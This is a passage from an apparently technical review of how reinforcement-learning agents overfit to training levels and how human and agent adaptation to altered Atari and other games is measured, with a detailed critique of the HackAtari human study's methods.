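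With generated levels, researchers can measure how an agent's performance depends on the number of levels it has seen.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained A3C agents in mazes containing objects that gave positive or negative rewards. The best possible return in every maze was 2.1, and running out of time cost a point. In the simplest mazes, the three best agents with convolutional networks averaged:

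| Training levels | Return on training levels | Return on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

All four groups played the training levels perfectly. But on new levels, the group trained on ten mazes lost points overall, while the group trained on 10,000 still played perfectly.

The researchers then tested how much the agents could memorise. In each training maze, every object had a 50% chance of having its reward reversed, so a normally good object might be bad in one maze and good in the next. Each maze kept the same reversals whenever it came up again. No general rule could predict which objects to collect, so an agent could do well only by remembering the individual mazes. With 1,000 such mazes, agents still scored 2.0 points in training and −0.1 on new mazes. With 10,000 mazes, the training score fell to 1.2 as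 the network began to run out of capacity.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the random elements of standard Atari tests would reveal this. They tested agents on the same few mazes used in training, sometimes with random starting positions or with sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's last move. The agents still scored high, although they did badly on new mazes. These agents responded to the screen, so they could recover from a repeated move. Adding random elements to a test therefore cannot replace testing on new levels.

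### How many levels does an agent need?

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured the effect of the number of levels more finely in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, using the game CoinRun. A character runs and jumps from the left side of a level to a coin on the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward.

The researchers trained PPO agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels and tested each agent on unseen levels from the same generator. Another group of agents received a newly generated level in every episode. All the agents trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times with new training sets. They compared the three-layer network from DQN with the deeper network from IMPALA. The figures are the percentage of levels solved:

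| Training levels | DQN network, training | DQN network, new levels | IMPALA network, training | IMPALA network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 training levels, both networks solved almost every level they had seen but only two-thirds of the new ones. The agents with unlimited levels played about two million different levels. Over the same number of plays, an agent with only 100 levels plays each one about 20,000 times, so it has many chances to learn responses that work only on that level. With 16,000 levels, it plays each one only about 125 times. It then gains less from solutions to individual levels and more from skills that work on all of them,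 such as jumping at the right distance from an obstacle.

The smaller network's training score fell as the number of levels grew, which suggests that it could no longer memorise them all. The larger network still solved about 98% of its training levels, and its score on new levels rose until it almost matched its training score. This required several thousand training levels, and Cobbe and colleagues point out that earlier work had used far fewer.

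Harder games require more training levels. In a larger version of CoinRun, where the agent searches for several coins, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones, and the gap closed only when agents trained on about 25,600 levels. In a maze game where the agent sees only the small area around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of those and 87% of new ones, and the gap closed at about 128,000 mazes. Both games require the agent to remember where it has been, and Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the memory networks they used may generalise poorly.

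Variety also helped in continuous control tasks. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that agents generalise well in simulation once the training data are diverse enough, but overfit more when they receive natural images. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents both within and outside the range of their training environments. Ordinary algorithms did better than methods designed specifically to improve generalisation.

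A high score on new CoinRun levels shows only that the agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts, because the generator never changes the rules or moves the coin away from the end of the level.

### Procgen and the gap since 2020

Cobbe's group at OpenAI extended the method to a set of 16 games, called Procgen, in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Procgen varies the layout of each level, the artwork, and where and when characters and objects appear. In 2020 it was used for a competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The organisers' report, *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), calls the competition the first in reinforcement learning to focus directly on generalisation across a broad set of generated tasks.

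Procgen tests usually train agents on only 200 levels, as in *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In the CoinRun experiments, agents trained on 100 to 500 levels still did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. Procgen scores therefore largely reflect how well an agent generalises from limited variety, not how well it could do with more levels.

The problem persisted in at least some of the games in 2023. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (2023) reports that when researchers trained agents in the usual way to collect reward on 200 levels, adding a memory network made the agents overfit in the games Maze and Jumper but had no apparent effect in Miner. Other training methods narrow the Procgen gap.

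### Difficulty and human players

Training and test levels made by the same generator are equally hard on average, so a harder test cannot explain a lower score on the new levels. An altered game, however, may be harder than the original. The scores of agents newly trained on it show only how hard it is for networks of the same design, not for people.

The early studies contain almost no data on how hard people would find the changes. Kansky and colleagues state that people have no trouble with their versions of Breakout, and Cobbe and colleagues say much the same about new levels, but neither team measured human performance. Farebrother and colleagues report no human scores on the Atari modes. Witty and colleagues recruited four people, who each played 30 games of Amidar, but used those games only to create starting positions for the agents.

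People do not always adapt immediately either. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a bicycle whose front wheel turns left when the rider turns the handlebars right. An experienced cyclist can take several months to learn to ride it.

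## How do people do on altered games, and is the comparison with agents fair?

The 2025 HackAtari study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, supplied the human scores that earlier work lacked. People played 15 Atari games and then an altered version of each, and their average scores went up on 13 of the 15. But every type of agent in the paper did worse on average when the games became simpler. The study is good evidence that ordinary people can cope with most of these changes. It is much less clear how far ahead of agents they are, because people and agents were tested under different conditions.

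### How the study worked

The researchers recruited 160 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. They used 15 games, each with one variation: Amidar, Asterix, Bank Heist, Bowling, Boxing, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, River Raid, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. Each participant practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15.

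The paper reports that 128 people remained after exclusions, but its main text also gives the number as 134. The difference is too small to affect the overall result. As of January 2026, the preprint had not been revised since its original version in May 2025, so the discrepancy remained.

People played the original game for 25 to 30 minutes before they reached the variation. Most of the agents had trained on it for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames a second. The people were therefore still beginners at these particular games, while the agents had long since finished learning. This difference causes many of the difficulties in comparing them.

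### What the participants scored

Scores fell only on Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. If scores on each game were equally likely to rise or fall, 13 or more rises out of 15 would occur about four times in 1,000, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern. For three of the games, the human results compare with those of PPO as follows:

| Game | People's average score | PPO on the same variation |
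|---|---|---|
| Freeway | Rose from 17.74 to 35.83 | Lost about 77% of its margin over random play |
| Pong | Rose to −12.2 | Fell from 18 to −15 |
| Space Invaders | Rose | Still scored higher than people |

Freeway shows the clearest contrast between people and PPO. The participants made 18.09 more crossings per game when the cars stood still, a 102% increase in raw score. The formula for performance change subtracts random-play scores, which are also slightly higher on the altered road, so people's gain comes to about 99%. PPO kept less than a quarter of its margin over random play.

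This result also holds in raw crossings, not just percentages. PPO would have needed more than 150 crossings on the ordinary road to still make 35.83 after losing 77% of its margin. The DQN agents that Farebrother and colleagues trained made 31.4. On the road with stationary cars, people with half an hour's experience clearly outplayed an agent with hundreds of hours.

The two games on which people did worse both involve finding routes through a maze. HackAtari can replace the maze in Ms. Pac-Man, for example, so the routes a person has just learned no longer help. Participants scored lower on these two variations even though they had more experience by then, so unless the drops are due to chance or tiredness, the variations are probably somewhat harder for people. If so, an agent's lower score on them is weaker evidence of a shortcut.

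The authors' poster also divides the 15 variations into strict simplifications and versions with "No Difficulty Change". Both types fit the authors' definition of a simplification, which requires only that people maintain their score. People should improve when a game gets easier, but their scores should stay about the same on a version that is no easier. A clear rise on one of those versions would suggest that people were still getting better at the game.

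### Practice on the original game

Every participant played the variation last. Their scores could have risen because the variation was easier or because they had become better players, and the study can't separate the two effects. In its simplest form, the problem is

observed change = effect of the variation + effect of extra practice.

The researchers measured only the total change in score. They had no control group that played the original game in both 15-minute sessions, which would have shown how much people improve with practice alone. Beginners tend to improve quickly in their first hour, so the practice effect may well be large. Tiredness or boredom could also have lowered scores in the last session, in which case the study underestimates how well people cope with the changes.

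The importance of this problem depends on the game. Crossing a road is obviously easier when the cars don't move, so no experiment is needed to show it. But for a variation that is supposed to be no harder than the original, the human scores are the main evidence. Suppose a change would lower people's scores by 10%, but another 15 minutes of practice raises them by 15%. Their scores would go up overall, and the researchers would class a slightly harder game as a simplification.

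Practice could hardly explain the whole result in Freeway. If people had lost the same share of their score as PPO did when the cars stopped, they would have made only about four crossings, and the additional practice would have had to raise that to nearly 36.

### Learning during the test

People also kept learning while they played the variation, but the agents did not. PPO played its thirtieth game with the same policy as its first. A game of Freeway lasts a little over two minutes, so a participant could finish about six in the 15 minutes. Someone who did badly in the first game could work out what had changed and play the rest differently.

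Only a person's first game on the variation is a zero-shot test, because after that the person has practiced the new task. So the average over 15 minutes measures a mixture of immediate adaptation and fast learning.

Averaging each person's games with the interquartile mean may hide the first attempt even more. This method drops each person's lowest scores, which are likely to be the earliest ones if the person is learning. In an invented example, a person averages 10 points on the original game and then scores 4, 8, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 and 22 in eight games on the variation. The interquartile mean is 15, an increase of 50% if random play scores zero, but the first score was 60% below the original average. A frozen policy like those in the HackAtari study doesn't learn between games, so its early and late scores differ only by chance.

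Freezing an agent can put it at a disadvantage. *Physical Atari* (2026) describes a platform on which robots learn Atari games in real time. The researchers let agents learn six games for six hours, then froze the policies and ran them on a different robot body. All six policies did measurably better on the body they had learned on, and in Pong even a tiny timing mismatch could greatly harm performance. In two of the games, the researchers then let the agent keep learning on the new body, and its performance improved.

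Even so, PPO might not have caught up if HackAtari had let it learn for the same 15 minutes. At 60 frames a second, 15 minutes is 54,000 frames, or about one frame for every 3,700 in its original training. Standard agents usually need far more experience than that to change their play substantially. If people can relearn a game in a few minutes and agents can't, that is a real difference in learning speed. But the study can't show how much of the human advantage was there in the first game and how much appeared later.

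### What the instructions revealed

The paper includes a screenshot of the participants' instructions, which name the modification. This suggests that at least some people knew what had changed before they started. The screenshot alone doesn't show whether everyone saw the same text or how much of it they understood.

Knowing the name of the change would help people more in some games than in others. In Freeway, a player can see almost at once that the cars have stopped. In Pong, the opponent's pauses are harder to spot, and a person who already knew about them could plan for them from the first point. The agents received only the screen and had no way to use a written hint.

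*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends that people complete the same tasks as AI systems under the same conditions, including the same instructions. Researchers can't follow this exactly with an agent that can't read. The closest equivalent would be to tell people how the controls work and let them discover the change themselves.

These differences affect how much one can infer from a score. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) draws on Firestone's 2020 distinction between performance, how well someone does on a particular test, and competence, the underlying ability. A test can misrepresent competence if researchers administer it differently to people and machines. In the HackAtari study, a hint could make people look more adaptable than they are. Unfamiliar controls and slow reactions could make people who fully understand a game look bad at it.

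### Percentages or points?

In Pong, the conclusion depends heavily on whether one compares changes or scores. PPO loses 85% of its margin over random play against the altered opponent, while people improve. But the final scores are close:

| | PPO | People |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the variation | −15 | −12.2 |
| Random-play score | −20.62 | −20.62 |
| Margin over random play | 5.62 | 8.42 |
| Human-normalised score | 0.16 | 0.24 |

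PPO and the participants both lose badly, PPO by about 21 to 6 on average and the participants by about 21 to 9. The human-normalised scores in the last row use a professional tester's 14.6 points as the standard, and by that standard the participants were poor players. On the Space Invaders variation, PPO still scores more than people do, even though people's scores rose.

Performance change makes beginners look better because they start only slightly above random play and have plenty of room to improve. If a person's score in Pong rises from −16.4 to −12.2, the gain is about four points per game, but the performance change is about +100%. PPO scores 18 on the original game, so even a perfect score of 21 would be an improvement of only 8%.

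However, the limit on how much PPO could improve doesn't explain why it got worse. An agent near the maximum could have kept its score, but PPO went from winning comfortably to losing heavily. The percentages therefore support the claim that PPO got worse while people did not, but they don't support a precise figure for the difference, such as the 176 percentage points between −77% and +99% in Freeway.

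Small margins also make the percentages unstable. Suppose random play scores zero, a player scores either 5 or 15 in any game with equal probability, and the variation makes no difference. If the player scores 5 on the original and 15 on the variation, the change is +200%, but the reverse is −67%. If the two scores are the same, the change is zero. The average over the four equally likely combinations is +33% rather than zero. Calculating the percentage from a group's average scores reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it in a small group.

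The people who played Boxing scored below random play on the original game, which makes their percentage hard to interpret. A player gains a point for landing a punch and loses one for taking a punch, so scores can be negative. If random play scores zero and a person goes from −2 to 4, the performance change is +300%. A person who goes from −2 to 0 has only reached the level of random play, but the change is +100%, the same as for someone who doubles their advantage over random play.

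The human result for Bowling has another problem, because the paper gives the random-play score on the original game as both 63 and 23. A person who scores 100 on that game beats random play by 37 points using the first figure and by 77 using the second, so the share of that margin kept on the variation would be about twice as large with 63 as with 23. The percentage for Bowling is best left out of the comparison until someone confirms the correct figure.

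Some results on the HackAtari poster are too large for the chart's scale, and one bar is labeled 7,064%. This means the player's margin over random play changed by about 70 times its original size. Such a large figure mainly shows how close the player was to random play at the start.

The HackAtari researchers answer the objection about unequal skill by pointing out that performance change compares each player's score with that player's own earlier score, so a person needn't be as good as PPO to show whether they can cope with the change. This is a reasonable reply if the question is only whether scores rise or fall. The measure is also less misleading than raw scores, which reflect reaction speed and hours of training as well as the ability to adapt. PPO's higher score in Space Invaders may simply show that it was much better at the game to begin with.

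But measuring each player against an earlier score doesn't remove the influence of that score. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare patients before and after treatment. *In medical research, what appears to be intuitive and sensible* warns that the starting value always strongly influences the change, and recommends adjusting for it even when the groups look balanced at the start. In the HackAtari study, the groups were far from balanced. In a game such as Pong, PPO starts near the maximum and most participants start near the bottom, so a statistical adjustment would require guessing how a much better human player or a much worse agent would respond.

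The study compares people who had little time to develop habits that work only in the original game with agents that had specialised in it completely. Someone who had played Ms. Pac-Man for hundreds of hours would know particular routes by heart and might lose a larger share of their score in a new maze. Experienced cyclists have the same kind of trouble in Zhang and colleagues' example, where the handlebars work in reverse. Data on such experienced players might change the result of the comparison.

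### Small groups

With 128 people and 15 games, each game had an average of eight or nine players, so the confidence intervals around the human averages are wide. For eight people, the usual 95% interval extends about 0.84 standard deviations either side of the average, and halving its width would take about 25 people per game. The rise across 13 games is much better supported than the exact figure for any one of them, and a small change on a single game could easily be due to chance.

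The sample also limits how far the results apply to people in general. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues that found three common faults in human baselines: small or convenience samples, different test items for people and models, and no report of uncertainty. The HackAtari study does report uncertainty intervals, and its people and agents play the same variations in the 15 games, though not in its broader comparison of agents.

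*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For Atari games, experience with video games probably matters more than schooling. An experienced player may need only a few seconds to understand a new version, while someone who rarely plays may still be learning the controls after half an hour. With eight people per game, one or two experienced players can noticeably raise the average.

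### A fairer experiment

Later work on altered games doesn't fill these gaps. In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues propose a protocol in which researchers report an agent's score on the original game, its score on the modified game and the performance change, none of which requires a human player.

A new study could separate practice from the effect of the variation by assigning people at random to three groups. All would begin with the same short practice session on the controls, using a different game, and then play two sessions of equal length. With invented scores for a game like Freeway, the results might be:

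| Group | First session | Second session | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, then variation | 18 | 36 | +18 |
| Original both times | 18 | 24 | +6 |
| Variation, then original | 30 | 24 | −6 |

The control group, who play the original twice, improve by six crossings from practice. Those who switch to the variation improve by 18, so the easier road accounts for the other 12. Their score is 50% higher than the control group's in the second session. A study with no control group, like HackAtari's, would have reported a 100% increase.

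The group that plays in the reverse order provides a second estimate. If practice helps equally in both orders, the effect of the variation is half the difference between +18 and −6, or 12 again. In their first session, people in this group score 30 on the variation with no experience of the original. People who played the original first score 36, so experience of ordinary traffic added six crossings. If both groups had scored the same, we couldn't tell from their success on the variation whether people had carried over a skill from the original. We would know only that the variation was easy for anyone, perhaps because of what people know before they ever play.

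The researchers should report the first game on the variation separately. For people, this is the nearest equivalent to testing a frozen policy, although they can still learn during that game. The researchers could compare it with the control group's first game in its second session, when both groups have had the same amount of practice. A plot of later games would show how quickly people improve. Some of the agents should also continue learning for the same amount of play, so that the study compares people with agents that are still learning as well as with frozen policies.

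To match starting skill, the researchers could save copies of each agent throughout its training and pair every participant with a copy that scores about the same on the original game. If people still adapted better than these partly trained agents, unequal skill could not explain the difference. The result is hard to predict, because Farebrother and colleagues found that their Freeway agent coped better with fast traffic partway through training than at the end. A less practised agent may therefore lose less when the game changes. Testing highly experienced players as well would show whether long practice also makes people worse at adapting.

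The instructions should explain the controls and the goal without mentioning the change. To measure how much a hint helps, the researchers could give one to half of the participants. They should also choose variations that are scored like the original and publish the rules for excluding participants before collecting data.

Testing all 15 games with 25 people in each of the three groups would require 1,125 participants, and splitting the groups to test the hint would require more. A study of five games would need 375, a little over twice the 160 in the HackAtari study. Freeway and Pong would be useful games to start with, because players see the change in Freeway immediately but have to notice the change in Pong during play.

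## What do other experiments with people and agents show?

Several other research groups have tested people and agents on the same games. Most of their experiments measure how fast a player learns a new game, not how well a practised player copes when a familiar game changes, so they can't establish how large the gap between people and agents is on altered games. They do show that much of the human advantage comes from what people already know about objects, causes and games. People slow down sharply when a game hides the cues that this knowledge depends on.

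### New goals in Frostbite

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) used the igloo-building game Frostbite to argue that people and deep networks learn different things from the same game. Even the best networks needed thousands of games to play well, and afterwards they could pursue only the goal they had trained for, on similar screens. A person who has learned the game can take up a new goal straight away, such as losing as quickly as possible by jumping into the water.

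A DQN agent has no way to receive such a request, as with the altered rewards in Kangaroo, so no experiment is needed to confirm that it fails. Lake and colleagues also claimed that people cope with changes to what they see, and that claim does concern zero-shot adaptation.

One reviewer of a draft by Lake and colleagues objected that DQN and people may be solving different tasks rather than the same task in different ways. Lake and colleagues largely agreed. They replied that people never start from scratch, and that machines meant to learn like people should face the human version of the task, in which a learner uses rich prior knowledge to solve a new problem quickly.

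*Preemptive Solving of Future Problems* (2025) proposes that people can switch goals quickly because, while pursuing one goal, they also imagine pursuing others within reach and store what they work out. If one of those goals later becomes the real task, they can reuse the stored result without planning again. Experiments in simple grid worlds and a two-dimensional version of Minecraft produced evidence that people do this. Some of their seemingly instant adaptation may therefore depend on earlier planning, which an agent trained on a single reward has no reason to do.

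### How fast people learn Atari games

*Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) measured how quickly beginners improve. The researchers recruited 127 people online to each play one game that was new to them: 71 played Frostbite, 18 Venture, 19 Amidar and 19 Stargunner. They told the players only which keys to use. They then compared the results with published scores for Double DQN (DDQN), an improved version of DQN.

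People beat random play within the first minute. Within 15 minutes, they matched the score of the professional tester from the 2015 DQN paper in three of the four games, and in Amidar they had made good progress toward it. Within a few minutes, they had also passed the score that DDQN reached after 115 hours of play. In Frostbite and Venture, they beat the score it reached after 920 hours.

The researchers chose those two games because people were already known to beat DDQN at them, and the other two because DDQN beats people, so the even split doesn't show which does better in general. The learning curves also favor people, because they show the highest score each person had reached so far, while the tester's score is an average over about 20 games. A highest score tends to rise with every extra game even if the person learns nothing. The researchers also point out that DDQN has to learn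 to see, whereas people start with a working visual system.

The curves confirm that beginners improve very fast at first, but they stop at 15 minutes. People in the HackAtari user study played for 25 to 30 minutes before the variation, so the curves can't show how much people were still improving at that point.

Further groups played Frostbite under different conditions. Some read the original instruction manual first, and some watched a video of a fairly good player for about a minute and a half. Others played with the birds, fish, crabs and clams blurred into unrecognisable shapes. The scores are for each person's first game:

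| Condition | People | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal game | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| Blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched a video first | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the manual first | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Reading the manual raised the first score about fivefold. People who watched the video could have copied what they saw, but the manual contained no moves to copy. Tsividis and colleagues therefore suggest that readers used it to build a mental model of how the game works, which they then used to plan.

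This result shows that a few sentences of text can help as much as several minutes of play. That makes the instructions in the HackAtari study more of a concern, because they named the modification. The fivefold increase isn't an estimate of how much those instructions helped, though, since a manual that explains a whole game to a beginner should help much more than the name of one change helps someone who already knows the rules.

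### Hiding what objects look like

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, changed a game's appearance while keeping its rules and solution the same. The original was a small game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, with about 3,000 actions. Another forty played a version whose new textures made the ladders, fire and princess unrecognisable, and they needed about two minutes and 6,500 actions. A deep reinforcement learning agent took about 4 million actions to solve either version.

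The agent had an extra "curiosity" reward, which encouraged it to seek out situations it couldn't yet predict. The game itself gave a reward only at the end, and A3C without curiosity was too slow to finish.

For the main experiment, the researchers built a larger game in which the player avoids spikes and enemies, fetches a key and takes it to a door. A new group of 120 people played each version, without any explanation of the goal:

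| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different positions visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
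| As with empty space, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, with decoys that hide where the objects are | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All these visual cues hidden at once | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

People used the pictures to work out what to do. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but with plain blocks only 42 of 120 did. The decoys hurt performance more, because people could no longer tell which places were worth exploring. When every platform looked different, people couldn't apply what they had learned about one platform to the next. Turning the game on its side, so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys raised the average time to about three minutes.

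With all the visual cues hidden, people moved around almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers more than doubled the pay, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty. Many participants said they could finish only by memorising the game. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found that agents memorised their mazes too. People may do the same when they have nothing in a game to generalise from.

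The larger game was too hard for the agent, so Dubey and colleagues tested the agent on altered versions of the small one. Plain blocks, decoys and filled-in empty space made no significant difference to the number of actions it needed. When no two platforms looked alike, it needed nearly twice as many. The researchers think this is because convolutional layers treat similar-looking things alike, which gives the network one of the assumptions people make.

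In this experiment the agent looks robust and people look fragile, the reverse of the HackAtari result. This is partly because the two experiments changed different things. HackAtari's stationary cars still look like cars on a road, so people can still use what they know. People would probably have done much worse if HackAtari had replaced the cars in Freeway with coins.

The tests also measured different abilities. Dubey and colleagues trained the agent from scratch on each version, so it never had to use a policy from one version in another. Their result shows that disguised objects don't make the game harder for an untrained network to learn, but not that an agent trained on the robot and the princess would still play well after the textures changed. It might not, because Blüml and colleagues' PPO agent fell from 391 points to 4 in Breakout when the paddle and ball turned red. The averages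 also include only successful training runs. Even on the disguised version, the agent took about 600 times as many actions as people did.

Each person also played only one version, so the experiment did not measure how someone who had mastered the original would cope with a disguised version. The closest evidence is anecdotal. The researchers had played an earlier version of the game hundreds of times, but found it extremely hard to finish one with hidden objects, reversed gravity and randomly reassigned keys.

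Plain blocks more than doubled people's time in this game, but blurred animals made no clear difference in Frostbite. The water, ice floes and igloo stayed recognisable in the blurred version, and knowing what a bird is doesn't help much in a game where birds push the player around. A key and a door, in contrast, reveal both the goal and the order of the steps. The Frostbite estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

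Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues hid rewards in empty space and placed a princess in plain view. Thirty people went straight to the princess, which ended the game, while an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Learning the rules of 90 games

People can still learn a game quickly when they don't recognise any of the objects. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, displayed every object as a single-coloured block and shuffled the colours between participants. People typically learned to play within a few minutes, using several hundred actions. The blocks stood out from the background, and blocks of the same colour behaved in the same way. These two cues mattered most in Dubey and colleagues' experiment, so people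 seem to depend more on general assumptions about objects than on knowing what a key is.

The study covered 90 simple games with four to six levels each. The researchers started from 27 games and made variants of each by changing the objects, their behaviour or the conditions for winning. Each of the 300 participants played six games, which gave 20 players per game. The researchers compared people with DDQN, Rainbow and their own agent, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent), using a measure of learning efficiency:

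κ = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who completes all four levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 4/1,000 = 0.004. A player who completes two of the four in 500 steps completes levels at the same rate but scores half as much, 0.002.

DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. The researchers say this is unsurprising, because people usually finish these games within 1,000 actions, and both agents are still trying moves at random at that point.

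EMPA was within a factor of ten of people, in either direction, on 79 games. It builds an explicit set of rules for each game and plans with them:

1. EMPA receives a list of the objects, where they are and which ones touch. It doesn't have to find them in an image.
2. It considers possible sets of rules, such as "blue blocks chase the player" or "touching red ends the game". The probability of a set of rules θ, given the states s and actions a so far, is p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ). All sets start out equally likely, so the ones that best predict what happened come out on top.
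3. It deliberately brings together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, because those contacts reveal the most about the rules.
4. It uses the most probable rules to simulate what would happen after different actions, and looks for a sequence that wins.

When the researchers replaced the planned exploration in step 3 with mostly random moves, EMPA failed badly in games that require a long chain of actions before anything useful happens.

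However, EMPA had a large advantage from the start. Its possible rules come from a subset of the language the designers used to write the games, so the correct rules were usually among the candidates from the beginning. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the method would work in environments that fit its assumptions less well. EMPA's success shows that this kind of knowledge is enough to learn these games at about human speed, but it doesn't show that the knowledge must be built in.

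The researchers report how quickly agents learned each variant, but this doesn't test adaptation because no participant played two variants of the same game. In Zelda, the player collects a key and reaches an exit while avoiding dangerous creatures. A variant with three keys was harder for everyone to learn, especially DDQN. People and EMPA solved the original within 500 steps and the variant within 2,000. DDQN won four levels of the original in 100,000 steps but took 800,000 to reach the third level of the variant.

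A result from one game, Butterflies, bears more directly on adaptation. DDQN solved the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps but couldn't solve the fifth within a million steps, because the arrangement of the obstacles changed slightly. Unlike a frozen policy, DDQN could keep learning during that level. People and EMPA had no trouble with it.

Pouncy, Tsividis and Gershman (2021), in *What Is The Model In Model-Based Planning?*, examined variation within one kind of task more directly by comparing people with planning agents in new grid-based video games. The agents all planned in the same way but represented the game differently. The researchers attribute people's flexibility to rules about objects and the relations between them.

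Suppose one player has learned "go three squares right, then two up" and another has learned "a key opens any door". If the designer moves the door, only the second player's knowledge still helps. The same reasoning could explain why people do well on Freeway with stationary cars. To confirm it, researchers would have to test predictions about people's mistakes as well as their scores.

### Children and agents in a virtual arena

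*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged 6 to 10 with 30 agents on tasks that neither group had seen before. The tasks imitate laboratory tests of animal intelligence. The player has to find food in a three-dimensional arena, sometimes behind a barrier or out of sight. Most of the agents used deep reinforcement learning, and all came from a 2019 competition whose organisers told developers which objects could appear but kept the tasks secret.

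The study used 40 tasks in ten groups. Children earned 61% of the available points on average, and agents earned 34%. Children and agents did about equally well at finding food in the open and choosing the better of two visible rewards. Children did significantly better in the other eight groups, although both did poorly at using objects as tools.

One group of tasks repeated earlier ones with the walls and floors in different colours. Some children reached the average pass mark in this group, but no agent did. The agent "ironbar", the highest scorer overall, was at the 97th percentile of the children for finding food in an open arena but at the 1st percentile on the recoloured tasks. "Trrrrr", the winner of the original competition, fell from the 46th percentile to the 18th, though it did about as well as the average child on the simplest recoloured task. Voudouris and colleagues suggest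 that the agents relied on shortcuts, but unfamiliar colours could also disrupt a network more generally. The competitors didn't disclose how they had trained their agents, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

The conditions favoured the children in some respects. They had twice as long for each task, to allow for slower reactions, and they watched a video that explained the rules. Every child did the tasks in the same order, from easy to hard, so they could learn as they went. Only 59 of the 107 children with any data completed all 40 tasks, and those who stopped may well have been the ones who struggled. The agents had an advantage too, because the researchers left out any that failed two of the four easiest tasks, though the same rule also removed seven children.

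Age made little difference to the children's scores. Children who often played games with a joystick tended to show a different pattern of results from the others, which suggests that video game experience affected their performance. This supports the concern that a few experienced players can distort a small group's average in the HackAtari study.

These agents date from 2019, so their results are weak evidence of what newer ones can do. *The Animal-AI Environment* describes an updated version of the arena that either a person or a computer model can control, so researchers could repeat the comparison.

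### Human scores in newer game tests

Game benchmarks published in 2026 often include human scores, but they mostly compare people with general-purpose AI models, not with agents trained on one game. One such benchmark, GameWorld, has 170 tasks in 34 games. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), all 18 combinations of model and interface scored below both a novice and an expert human player, even though the games paused while the models chose their next move. *VISTA* (2026) reports that the two players were computer science graduate students, each with the same limit of 100 actions per task as the models. Scores from two students can show that the tasks are possible, but not how well people in general would do.

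*AI GameStore* (2026) has a broader sample. It adapts existing games made for people, and 106 participants recruited through Prolific each played ten of the adapted games for two minutes. Other participants rated clips of the source games as much more similar to the adapted games than clips of unrelated games (79.7 compared with 29.9). The experiment therefore provides human scores on altered games, with little time for practice. But it didn't measure how well the same people played the source games, so nobody can calculate a performance change like HackAtari's.

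Benchmark designers may also select games that people can solve. *VISTA* reports that ten first-time players tried each candidate game for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, and that the organisers kept a game only if at least two players finished it. People are therefore more likely to succeed on the remaining games than on games chosen without that filter.

### Unusual opponents in Go

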